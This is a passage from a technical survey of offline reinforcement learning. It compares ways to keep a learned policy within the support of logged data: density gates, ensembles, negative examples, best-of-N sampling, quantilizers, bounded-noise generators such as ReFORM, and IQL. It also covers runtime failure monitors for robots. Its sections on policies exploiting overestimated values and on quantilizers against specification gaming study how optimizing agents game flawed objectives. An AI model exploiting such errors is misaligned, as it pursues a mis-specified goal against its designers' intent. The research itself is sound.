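In the earlier model, the standard deviation shrinks from 0.1 at logged states to 0.05 at an unseen one, so the gate accepts the action 0.62 with a log density of 2.0. Suppose the state is a single number, logged states follow N(0.5, 0.3²), and the unseen state is s = 3. A threshold of τ = −2.94 on the joint log density of state and action rejects 1% of logged pairs. Adding the state's log density of −34.4 lowers the action's score from 2.0 to −32.4. No other action in that state scores noticeably higher, so the gate rejects them all.

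A sum also lets a common state make up for a rare action. In the false-bump model, a gate on the action density alone rejects a = 0.8 if its threshold rejects 1% of logged actions. The joint gate with the same rejection rate accepts a = 0.8 in about three quarters of logged states. The joint gate accepts rarer actions as the number of state dimensions grows. The running robot has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. If all 23 were independent and normally distributed, the joint gate's minimum action density in a typical logged state would be one-fiftieth of the action-only gate's. Separate thresholds for the state and the action avoid this but cause a few more false rejections.

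In practice p̂(s) is another learned model with the same weaknesses as the action model. Held-out likelihood does not test it at unseen states, and recording a lab value as a logarithm changes its ranking of states. States also usually have more dimensions than actions, especially when they include camera images, so the likelihood paradox is a greater danger. Exploitation of the model's errors is a smaller problem, because training only at logged states cannot steer a policy toward states that p̂ overrates, although training on simulated states can.

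### Filtering out rare states

A state can also appear too rarely in the log to give reliable estimates. If it appears once, a count of logged actions gives the action taken there a conditional probability of 100%, and a conditional gate accepts that action based on one outcome. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) tests several existing methods on small problems built around this flaw. As the log grew and began to include rare events, these methods succeeded less often, and they recovered only when the log was very large.

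Their remedy is to filter backups by the joint density. The target becomes r + γ max_a′ ζ(s′,a′) Q(s′,a′), where ζ is 1 if the estimated joint density is at least b and 0 otherwise. An unsupported pair therefore has a value of zero, which is the lowest possible value in their setting and the value of certain death in the sepsis example.

For continuous actions, Liu and colleagues started from BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' method, which chooses among actions sampled from an autoencoder. They fitted a second autoencoder to the states and blocked backups from any next state whose ELBO fell below the 2nd percentile of the log. On 100,000 steps from a noisy controller of the hopping robot, BCQ first improved on plain imitation and then lost its gains. With the state filter, it kept them. The experiment, which used one robot and five random seeds, shows that discounting rare states helps. Because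 the next states all came from the log, it does not test whether the autoencoder recognizes states outside it.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a way to check b using only the logged data, which is to compute the share of logged states where the final policy's action passes the filter and lower b if that share is small. This check can detect a filter that is too strict but not one that is too lenient, because a false accept counts as a pass.

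Their theorem bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy that rarely leaves the filtered region. One term is

6 C V_max ε_μ / (1−γ)³

where V_max is the largest possible value, ε_μ is the total variation distance between the estimated and true joint densities, and C is an upper limit on any policy's state-action density divided by b. This assumption is weaker than GORMPO's, which requires accuracy at every point. A false bump with 1% of the probability in every state gives an ε_μ of only 0.01. But with γ = 0.99 the term is 6 million · C ε_μ V_max, and no policy can fall short by more than V_max. The bound is informative only if C ε_μ is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

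### State scores in robot monitors

Some runtime monitors for robots apply state scores to camera images. Developers judge these monitors by whether an alarm predicts that the task will fail. This is different from detecting a lack of support, since a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar state and fail in a familiar one.

Xu and colleagues derived two scores from a flow fitted to the robot's observations. One is the log density. The other, their best state score, maps the observation to the flow's noise space and uses only the squared distance from the center. It leaves out the volume term of the change-of-variables rule, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so it is not a density of the observation. They also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. When they changed the towel or its starting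 position but kept a threshold calibrated on ordinary runs, many scores also flagged most of the successful runs.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, reduced such false alarms by raising an alarm only when the observation was unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions were widely spread. Over five tasks, the average of the detection rate on failed runs and the acceptance rate on successful ones was 78%, against 69% for the noise-space score of Xu and colleagues. When either sign alone could raise the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but flagged 95% of the successful runs. A threshold set to raise fewer alarms still flagged 57% of them. A support gate with separate state and action thresholds also rejects on either sign, so it may trigger requests for help very often. However, this monitor measured the spread of the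 policy's actions, not their density under a behavior model.

A simple density can be enough on some tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian to the internal features of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Its score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which equals −2 times the Gaussian's log density plus a constant. The area under the score's precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for one policy on a kitchen task and 0.58 for another policy on a task with cups. *VLA-FAIL* also checks for abrupt changes of plan, because some failures start in ordinary-looking scenes. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) scores a short window of observations and actions together, which is closer to a joint density.

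Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared several monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, across six tasks. For the last column of the table, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The numbers are AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Score | Trained on failed runs | All tasks | Unseen tasks |
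|---|---|---|---|
| Log density of image features | No | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| Random network distillation on observations | No | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Noise-space score on the policy's activations | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Spread of the policy's sampled actions | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Classifier on the policy's activations | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |

On new tasks, the density scores lose most of their ability to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, probably because nearly every observation is unfamiliar in both. A support gate should reject all of those unfamiliar states, so the drop is partly due to testing the scores on a different goal. The AUROC does not show whether the scores were low enough for a gate to reject the states.

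### Taking the lowest density in an ensemble

An ensemble is meant to reduce errors that differ from one model to the next. The engineer fits several density models to the same log from different random starting weights and scores each action by the lowest density any model assigns it. The pessimistic imitator also takes a minimum, but over idealized candidates.

Suppose five models each have a false bump like the one at 0.8, but at independent random places between −1 and 1. The minimum of their densities accepts a false region only if all five accepted intervals overlap, which happens in about one ensemble in 20,000. The minimum also helps at unseen states. If two models both have a standard deviation of 0.05 at such a state, a gate with a log-density threshold of −1.93 rejects every action once their means differ by more than 0.28. This is possible because the minimum of several different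 densities integrates to less than 1, so the bound that guarantees some action will pass any low enough threshold no longer applies.

These gains depend on the errors being independent, but models trained alike share many errors because they learn from the same log, with the same gaps, and use the same objective and network design. In the driving example, five Gaussians fitted to the drivers all peak at 0, so even the lowest of the five densities is high enough there for the collision to be accepted. Different starting weights can't help, because the error comes from the Gaussian shape. Adding a flow that represents both groups of drivers would lower the minimum at 0, so an ensemble of different model families is probably better than several copies of one.

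The evidence on taking the minimum density over an ensemble is mostly indirect. The ensembles that Rudner and colleagues trained still collapsed in some regions away from the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because they require a lot of computation and because random network distillation, the technique that Nikulin and colleagues used, had outperformed them in earlier work. That work treats ensembles as general novelty detectors, so it is weak evidence about a minimum over densities. A minimum also lowers the scores of logged actions, so the engineer has to recalibrate the threshold on the minimum.

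### Training on negative examples

Maximum likelihood has no term for unlogged actions. Negative examples supply one. A classifier learns to tell logged actions from actions drawn from another distribution q(a|s). With equal numbers of both, its ideal output is D = π_β/(π_β + q), so that

log[D/(1−D)] = log π_β(a|s) − log q(a|s)

The simplest choice of q is uniform over all actions. In the false-bump example, about 5.5% of random actions fall in the falsely accepted interval, so a hundred random actions per state would include five or six from that interval, and the classifier could learn to reject it. With six action dimensions, random negatives would almost always miss a false region, for the same reason that random tests do.

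The policy's own actions are better negatives because they come from the falsely supported region that the optimizer has already found. If the policy moves to a = 0.825, the classifier's training data will include many negatives there and no logged actions. The policy will then move toward the next falsely supported region, so the classifier needs refitting as the policy changes. Each refit also has to include the old negatives, or the classifier may again score the first region as supported and the policy could return to it.

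Training the discriminator on negatives sampled from the policy can also make the gate reject good actions inside the support. Where the policy's density at a supported action is nine times the behavior policy's, the discriminator's output D is 0.1, and a gate on D might reject the action. Adding log π(a|s) to the log odds corrects for this by recovering log π_β(a|s), but it requires a policy whose density is easy to compute, such as a Gaussian. DASCO comes close to this repair because it keeps training its discriminator on the policy's samples, but it uses the output as a score without the correction.

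Conservative Density Estimation (CDE), the method of *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation*, sounds like the same repair, but the density that it makes conservative is the learned policy's own occupancy. It requires

μ_π(s,a) ≤ k · u(s,a)

at unseen actions, where μ_π is how often the policy visits a state and takes an action, and u combines logged states with uniformly random unseen actions. The paper's settings imply k = 0.03, so the ideal policy spends at most 3% of its discounted time on unseen actions at logged states.

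To enforce the cap, CDE draws five random actions for each logged state in a batch and lowers their estimated advantage wherever it is too high. It counts an action as unseen if the action lies at least one standard deviation of the fitted behavior model from the logged action. The behavior model is an ordinary mixture of three Gaussians, fitted only to logged actions and not refitted as the policy changes. The penalty on CDE's final policy includes this model's log density with a weight of 0.9, so if the model wrongly assigns high density to an unsupported action, the error still lowers the penalty on that action.

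The random actions cover little of a large action space, and CDE's guarantee depends on how close the nearest sample is to any given unseen action. With five samples and six action dimensions, each from −1 to 1, the theorem guarantees at 95% confidence only that some sample lies within 1.84 of the unseen action in every dimension, out of a total width of 2. With 5,000 samples, that distance falls to 0.58.

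CDE did best where rewards or data were scarce. On three maze tasks with sparse rewards it scored 490 in total, against 412 for the best other method, and it held up better than most other methods when trained on 1% of the logged runs. On six ordinary locomotion datasets it trailed Conservative Q-Learning, 460 to 494. Giving the random actions a larger share of the training lowered CDE's success rate, partly because the policy's penalty then pulled the policy toward random behavior. CDE's cap covers only logged states. The method also assumes that the agent starts where the logged runs started, so the paper leaves out AntMaze.

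Real failures are more informative negatives than random actions. In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the classifier that also learned from failed runs had the smallest drop in score among the top scorers when the tasks were new. Xu and colleagues had warned that such a classifier may not generalize to new kinds of failure, but it mostly generalized on these six tasks. A fixed log has no equivalent negatives for support. The sepsis log contains deaths, but clinicians gave every treatment in it.

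### Lowering the Q-function where the density is low

Chae and colleagues' Flow Actor-Critic lowers the Q-value of the policy's proposed action if the flow gives that action a density below the threshold. These actions thus serve as negative examples for the Q-function but not for the flow, which stays frozen. A separate penalty keeps the policy's action close to the one that the flow generates from the same random noise.

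A false accept turns off the correction, and the threshold determines how often this happens. In the false-bump model, the density at a = 0.825 is about 0.07. The global threshold, the lowest density of any logged pair, would be far below that in a log of realistic size, so the Q-value of 4.1 would go uncorrected. The local threshold is the density of the action logged in that state. If that action lies one standard deviation from the mean, the threshold is about 2.4 and the penalty weight at a = 0.825 is 0.97. The weight is zero only when the logged action was very unusual, which is true of about 0.5% of logged actions. However, the local threshold also penalizes supported actions that are rarer than the logged one. If the logged action was the mean, an action two standard deviations away receives a weight of 0.86.

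Chae and colleagues varied how widely the agent searched for high Q-values by drawing between 1 and 50 candidate actions from the trained policy and executing the one with the highest Q-value. Without the density penalty, performance dropped sharply as the number of candidates grew, but with the penalty it stayed level. This is good evidence that the penalty removes many of the overestimates near the policy's actions. However, 50 samples from one policy is a mild search, and the researchers measured returns without checking whether the chosen actions were in support.

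On 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer and harder collection than D4RL, Flow Actor-Critic averaged 60.3, while flow Q-learning, which lacks the density penalty, averaged 43.6. Chae and colleagues name reliance on the flow's accuracy as the method's main limitation, because if the flow misses part of a varied dataset, the penalty lowers the values of good actions. The penalty also acts only at logged states, so it doesn't help a policy that reaches an unseen state after deployment.

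### Whether a more expressive model is enough

Chae and colleagues chose a flow after comparing five models on two-dimensional actions that form four clusters. The Gaussian's density peaked in the empty center. The autoencoder found the clusters, but its ELBO was quite different from the true density. A diffusion model with 50 denoising steps generated good samples, but its ELBO hardly separated the clusters from the gaps. Only the flow did well at both sampling and density estimation, and its density estimate also failed when it used three integration steps instead of ten. The comparison is evidence about false accepts because a plot can show the whole two-dimensional action space. However, it covers only one state, and a six-dimensional action space can't be plotted this way.

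A flexible model therefore repairs the mistake in the driving example, but it may still be wrong elsewhere in the space. A single Gaussian has one peak, and its errors lie near or between the logged clusters, where an engineer can look for them, whereas a flow or a large mixture can put a narrow false peak anywhere.

The comparisons on control tasks by Han, Wu, Tumay and their colleagues do not consistently favor expressive models either. In the tables of Chae and colleagues, EPQ, a 2024 method that sets its Q-function penalty partly from an autoencoder's ELBO, averages 90.9 on the locomotion datasets, against 88.2 for Flow Actor-Critic. Flow Actor-Critic leads on AntMaze by 90.5 to 71.0, but both its policy and its density model are more expressive, so the lead can't be attributed to better detection alone.

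## Limits on how hard the policy can search

An imperfect density model does less harm if policy optimization cannot exploit its errors. Several methods therefore leave the model unchanged and restrict how the policy can use it.

### Choosing the best of N samples

BCQ (Fujimoto et al.) draws several actions from a generative model of the logged data, lets a second network shift each one by a limited amount, and takes the result with the highest Q-value. The shift reduces the number of samples needed, but it can move an action outside the region the model covers. In tests on robot demonstrations, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) found that removing the shift often helped.

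Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, drop the shift altogether. Their agent draws N actions from the fitted model and takes the one with the highest Q-value, both when it acts and in the backup, whose target becomes

r + γ max_{i≤N} Q(s′,a_i), with each a_i drawn from π̂_β(·|s′)

With N = 1, training estimates the value of the cloned behavior policy. As N grows, the result approaches the best policy inside the model's support.

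The agent can take an action from a given region only if at least one of the N samples falls there. The probability of that is at most N times the region's probability under the model, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as it is under the model. This cap applies to each action, whereas a KL budget limits an average. If the model produces an action once in 100 million tries, an agent with N = 10 takes it at most once in 10 million, however high the action's Q-value.

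The false-bump model puts 1% of its probability around a = 0.8, and the Q-function Q̂ = 5a ranks any sample from this bump above nearly every other action. The table assumes that Q̂ is correct for the logged actions and that every action in the bump has a true value of −3.

| N | Choices that fall in the bump | Average estimated value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
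| 4 | 3.9% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 27.5% | 1.86 | −0.07 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 3.04 | −1.44 |

The true value peaks at about N = 8 and then falls, while the estimated value keeps rising. Someone choosing N from the Q-function alone would pick the largest N available.

The cap makes held-out likelihood more useful than it is with a density threshold. A model that is κ nats worse than the true distribution has at most 1 − e^(−κ) of its probability outside the support, so an agent that chooses among N samples takes an unsupported action at most N(1 − e^(−κ)) of the time at logged states. With κ = 0.01 and N = 10 the limit is 10%, close to the 9.6% in the table, though κ can't be determined from the log alone. A density threshold has no such limit, because a policy can take a falsely accepted action every time.

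Ghasemipour and colleagues tried values of N from 5 to 400 on D4RL. With an accurate model, a larger N should never hurt. Returns did rise with N on some logs, but they drifted down on the medium-expert logs. Five samples were enough to improve clearly on the cloned policy in almost every locomotion setting. On a log of random behavior from the running robot, taking the best of five random actions raised the return from about 0 to about 2,000.

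With a VAE in place of the autoregressive model, which generates an action one dimension at a time, the scores were much lower and never rose steadily with N. Yet actions sampled directly from the two models had earned almost identical returns. The average quality of a model's samples is therefore a poor guide to performance once a Q-function selects among them.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, August 2026) shows the same rise and fall on harder tasks. In that study, a separately trained Q-function chooses among samples from a frozen policy that was trained only to imitate the log. The table gives success rates on two OGBench manipulation tasks.

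| N | Moving two cubes | Solving a button puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 78.2% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 76.4% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to samples from outside the data that the Q-function overrates. That fits the false-bump table, but they did not check whether the selected actions had support in the data, and ordinary ranking errors among supported actions would also grow with N. Computation time did not limit N, because a decision took about half a millisecond even with 32 candidates. The best N differs between the two tasks, and Lin and colleagues found it by running the policy. N is easier to tune than SPOT's λ because changing it requires no retraining, but someone with only a log would still have to guess the best value.

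### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a related rule for agents whose goals contain mistakes. The agent, which Taylor named a quantilizer, ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (Machine Intelligence Research Institute announcement, *New paper*, 2015). With q = 0.1, it samples from the top 10%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states that a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. With N = 1/q, this is the same cap as for the best of N samples, but a quantilizer uses more of the allowance. In the false-bump example with q = 0.1, the top tenth of the model's probability consists of the bump's 1% and the best 9% of the rest. The agent lands in the bump 10% of the time, and its average true value is 0.51, against 0.41 for the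 best of ten samples. With q = 0.01, the top hundredth is almost exactly the bump, and the agent lands there nearly every time.

The cap also bounds how much Q̂ can overestimate the policy's value. If Q̂ never underestimates and its average overestimate under the base distribution is k, then its average overestimate under the quantilizer is at most k/q. In the example, Q̂ is too high by about 7 on 1% of the model's probability, so k is 0.07 and the bound is 0.7. The estimated value is 1.21 and the true value is 0.51, so the actual overestimate is also 0.7.

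Carey recounts Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. The proof also covers strategies that take an action with zero probability under the base distribution, and for those the possible loss has no limit. Rules that pick one continuous action by maximizing a weighted sum of value and imitation, such as SPOT's, have the same problem because any single point has probability zero.

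Like a KL budget, these guarantees are relative to the base distribution. If the base is π̂_β, it includes the false bump, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose actions there up to ten times as often as π̂_β does.

Repeated decisions weaken the cap. A three-day stay in intensive care contains 18 four-hour steps. If a bump holds 1% of the model's probability at each step, an agent that copied the model would enter it at least once in about 17% of such stays, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step would do so in about 85%. MIRI reports that Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

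One way around this is to rank whole runs instead of single actions, so that the factor 1/q applies once per run. Carey tested this in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, training networks to imitate only the demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored high on that reward and low on the intended one, and the quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. The quantilizers improved substantially on plain imitation only for the hopping robot with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Quantilization did only moderately well in the pinball game, the one task where the theory offered a guarantee.

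### Acting through the generator's noise

Sampling becomes inefficient when good actions are rare in the log. Another family of methods trains the policy to choose the generator's input. A generator such as a VAE decoder or a flow turns a state and a noise value z into an action. Normally z is random. Here the policy picks z, and the frozen generator turns it into an action:

a = G(s, z) with z = π(s)

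Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) introduced this approach to offline learning in *PLAS*, using a conditional VAE. Because the generator learned to produce logged actions, they expected its outputs to stay within the data without a penalty. The policy can also choose a rare action as easily as a common one, so behavior density does not constrain it.

The expectation fails if the policy chooses noise outside the range the generator was trained on. Standard normal noise falls within 3 of zero 99.7% of the time, so an input of 4 rarely occurs in training and an input of 10 practically never does. If the Q-value rises as the noise z increases, gradient steps keep increasing z, and the generator has to extrapolate. *Let Offline RL Flow* (Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a flow trained on points that form two interleaved half circles. The flow's ordinary samples matched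 the data, but scaling up the noise put more and more samples outside it.

PLAS limits each noise dimension to between −2 and 2, but the best limit depends on the data. On the walking robot, Akimov and colleagues found that the best limit was 3 for the medium data, 2 for medium-replay and 1 for medium-expert. Limiting each dimension separately also lets the policy choose noise that is unlikely overall. If all six noise dimensions are at their limits of ±2, the noise is 4.9 from the center, and only about 0.05% of samples from a standard normal distribution are that far out.

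Conservative Normalizing Flows (CNF) adds a tanh layer to the flow, which confines the noise to values between −1 and 1, and trains the flow with uniform noise over that whole range. The policy's output also passes through a tanh, so the policy can only pick noise values from the range used in training, and there is no separate limit on the noise to tune.

On the running robot, replacing the uniform noise with unbounded normal noise lowered the returns substantially. The two kinds of flow had almost identical training and validation likelihoods, so held-out likelihood would not have revealed the difference. CNF averaged 81.9 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 57.8 for PLAS and 77.3 for Implicit Q-Learning in the CNF paper's runs. Its total of 737.5 is below SPOT's 773.0. CNF also doesn't fully test hard search, because it trains its policy to reproduce logged actions, weighted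 by their advantage, instead of maximizing the Q-value freely.

Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the noise normal but let its mean and spread depend on the state, and they limit the policy to a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of the mean. They train it inside a learned simulator that models states and actions jointly, and they argue that restricting the policy to supported actions makes unfamiliar states hard to reach there. The simulator's errors still accumulate over long simulated runs, and users must still choose the number of standard deviations.

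### ReFORM and reflected flows

In *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, February 2026), the policy maximizes the Q-value with no penalty. The method first trains a flow to imitate the logged actions, using noise drawn uniformly from the smallest ball that encloses the action space. For six action dimensions, each limited to −1 to 1, the ball's radius is about 2.45. A second flow is then trained only to produce noise that the first flow turns into actions with high Q-values.

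The second flow moves a noise point in ten small steps, and a step could leave the ball. ReFORM corrects any step that does. If the current point is z, the step is vΔt and the new point ẑ = z + vΔt lies outside, the method uses

ẑ − ⟨vΔt, n⟩ n, where n = ẑ/‖ẑ‖

The correction removes the part of the step that points outward. With a ball of radius 1, a step of (0.3, 0.2) from the point (0.9, 0) lands at (1.2, 0.2), and the correction moves it to about (0.88, 0.15), which is inside the ball. The corrected point always equals ⟨z,n⟩n, which cannot be longer than the starting point z, so a point that starts in the ball stays there. The policy therefore produces only actions that the cloned flow could produce.

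This separates ReFORM from methods that limit the policy's distance from the behavior policy. The same paper proves that any positive limit on the Wasserstein distance still allows some unsupported actions. Flow Q-learning uses this distance, which measures how far probability has to move.

ReFORM was tested on 40 OGBench tasks, half with logs from an expert and half with logs from a noisy, poor policy. It had the best overall profile of scores on both halves, except over a narrow range of scores on the noisy logs, where a variant of flow Q-learning matched it. ReFORM used the same values on every task for the settings that limit the policy, though training length varied by task, while its rivals used values tuned for each environment. The rivals that came closest on the expert logs did much worse on the noisy ones.

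ReFORM's ablations, run on one task with noisy data, isolate the effect of bounding the noise. With unbounded normal noise in both flows, the agent learned nothing. When the cloned flow kept normal noise but the policy could use only a ball containing a set share of that noise, from 10% to 90%, the scores depended heavily on the share and never reached ReFORM's. A simpler noise policy that could produce only one cluster of noise values also did worse than ReFORM.

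### What "by construction" guarantees

ReFORM's theorem compares the policy with the cloned flow, not with the behavior policy. Zhang and colleagues say that the policy inherits any unsupported actions the cloned flow produces. The false-bump model shows how much this can matter. It can be written as an increasing function from uniform noise u between −1 and 1 to an action a. The bump holds 1% of the probability, so it occupies the noise values above 0.98, which are all inside the training range.

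Bounding the noise limits which actions the policy can take, but not how often it takes them. Because Q̂ = 5a rises with a, and a rises with u, every gradient step increases u until the action reaches the bump. The policy then takes an action from the bump every time, while the best of ten samples does so 9.6% of the time. A density penalty puts a valley between the logged actions and the bump, which gradient steps often fail to cross, but the noise policy has no such valley.

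Even an excellent generator can produce some unsupported actions. Its map from noise to actions is continuous and the ball of allowed noise values has no gaps, so the set of actions it can produce has no gaps. In the driving example, where drivers steer 1 unit left or right of an obstacle, some noise value in the ball must produce steering straight ahead. If the flow fits the drivers perfectly, random sampling produces steering within 0.5 of the center only about 3 times in 10 million. But a policy that chooses its noise can choose such an action every time if the Q-function overrates the collision, and the log contains no collisions to correct the Q-function.

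ReFORM also trains a faster one-step copy of the cloned flow and uses it to compute backup targets. The theorem does not cover errors in that copy.

The guarantee means very little at an unseen state, because the generator still turns every noise value into some action. A density gate with a high enough threshold may reject every action there and call a person, but a bounded-noise policy always returns an action, as does a policy that chooses among N samples. A system that uses either method still needs a separate check for unseen states.

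### Learning only from logged actions

A policy cannot exploit a density model that training never consults. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) computes its backup targets from logged actions alone. It learns a value V(s) for each state and trains the Q-function toward r + γV(s′), so no step takes a maximum over unlogged actions. To make V(s) reflect the better logged actions, IQL fits it with a lopsided squared error,

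|τ − 1(Q(s,a) < V(s))| · (Q(s,a) − V(s))²

where the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when Q is above V as when it is below.

The patient in the earlier example has two logged treatments, worth 70 and 66, and a third that nobody used and the network values at 95. If clinicians chose the better logged treatment 10% of the time, V is 68, compared with a plain average of 66.4 and a true maximum of 70 over the logged treatments. The false 95 does not enter the calculation. But if clinicians chose the better treatment only 1% of the time, V is about 66.3, and that treatment barely raises the values of earlier states. Lin and colleagues blame this effect for IQL's weaker results on their puzzle task, where good outcomes are rare and many steps away.

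IQL then extracts a policy by weighted cloning, which maximizes

E_(s,a)∼D[exp(h·A(s,a)) · log π(a|s)], with A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The setting h controls how strongly the policy favors better actions. With h = 1, a logged action with an advantage of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. With h = 0, the policy imitates the log.

This objective also uses only logged actions, but the resulting policy can still take unsupported ones. Suppose the policy is a single Gaussian, and steering right around the obstacle has an advantage 1 higher than steering left. With h = 1, the mean of the fitted policy is 0.46, more than five standard deviations from where any driver steered. The fit itself put the policy there, as it did with the density model in the same example. The policy did not exploit an error in the Q-function, because the Q-function was never evaluated at that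 action.

Lin and colleagues measured how far such policies drift by marking the region that contains 95% of a cloned policy's actions and counting the actions outside it. The share outside was 6.8% for the cloned policy itself, 31.3% for CRR (a weighted-cloning method), and 16.8% for a method that maximizes the Q-value with a cloning penalty. These figures overstate the danger, because a policy that correctly favors rare logged actions also leaves the 95% region. They show that weighted cloning changes the policy a great deal, but they don't show that its actions lack support.

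### Separating the final policy from value learning

IQL's values do not depend on the policy, so an engineer can change how hard the final policy searches without affecting the backups. Lin and colleagues did this on 30 OGBench tasks. IQL with a policy trained by weighted cloning succeeded 47.9% of the time on average. Using the same kind of Q-function to choose among samples from a purely cloned policy gave a success rate of 68.5%. A Q-function from ordinary Q-learning, used the same way, reached about 61.5%. On the puzzle task, choosing among samples from the weighted policy peaked at 71.6%, below the 78.2% for samples from the cloned policy.

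With this arrangement, the policy never trains against the Q-function's errors, but the agent can only pick actions that the cloned policy proposes. If an excellent action appears once in 10,000 samples, 32 samples will include it about 0.3% of the time, and a larger N also lets in more false accepts.

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, started from TD3+BC, which maximizes the Q-value while penalizing squared distance from the logged action. Raising a setting T weakens the penalty and lets the policy move farther. They replaced the single policy with a chain of four. The first stays near the logged actions and is used to compute the backup targets. Each later policy stays near its predecessor, and only the last one acts. The table gives average scores on the nine D4RL locomotion tasks.

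| Strength of improvement T | TD3+BC | Chain of four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5 and up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10 and up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

TD3+BC collapses as the penalty weakens, while the chain works across a much wider range of penalty strengths. In a separate check, the chain's first policy stayed closer to the logged actions than TD3+BC's did, while its last policy moved farther away. Backups can therefore stay cautious while the deployed policy searches harder, without errors from that search entering the value estimates. Choi and colleagues caution that distance from logged actions does not show which Q-function is more accurate.

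Searching harder can ruin the final policy even when the values do not depend on that policy. In the runs with IQL's Q-function, longer chains improved the hopping robot's medium-replay score at some strengths. On expert data for the hopping and running robots, longer chains made scores collapse at a strength where a single weighted-cloning step still did well. Expert data cover few actions and leave little room for improvement, so more search mostly adds risk.

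### The repairs compared

The table sets these limits beside the repairs to the density model, the divergence penalties and the methods that train on disturbed states.

| Repair | Failure addressed | Cost | Remaining hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the state as well as the action | High action density at unseen states | A second density model and more false rejections | The state model extrapolates too |
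| Lowest density in an ensemble | Errors that differ between models | Several models and a new threshold | Errors that the models share |
| Negative examples from the policy | False regions the optimizer has found | Refitting as the policy changes | Regions it has not found yet |
| Lower Q-values where density is low | Overestimates at actions the gate rejects | Lower values for good, rare actions | A false accept switches the correction off |
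| KL budget | Large average departures from the model | Blocks useful changes inside the support | Moving into a false region costs few nats |
| Training on disturbed states | Drift away from the log | Usually a learned model of the environment | Disturbances larger than those in training |
| Best of N samples | Unlimited search for false accepts | Extra samples, and an N that needs tuning | Risk grows with N and with the number of steps |
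| Quantilizer | Unlimited search for false accepts | Gives up the highest-valued actions | Errors in the base distribution, repeated decisions |
| Bounded noise, including ReFORM | Noise outside the generator's training range | Training through a frozen generator | The policy can use a false region every time, and never refuses to act |
| IQL with weighted cloning | Extrapolation error in backups | Rare good actions count for little | The fitted policy can still take unsupported actions |
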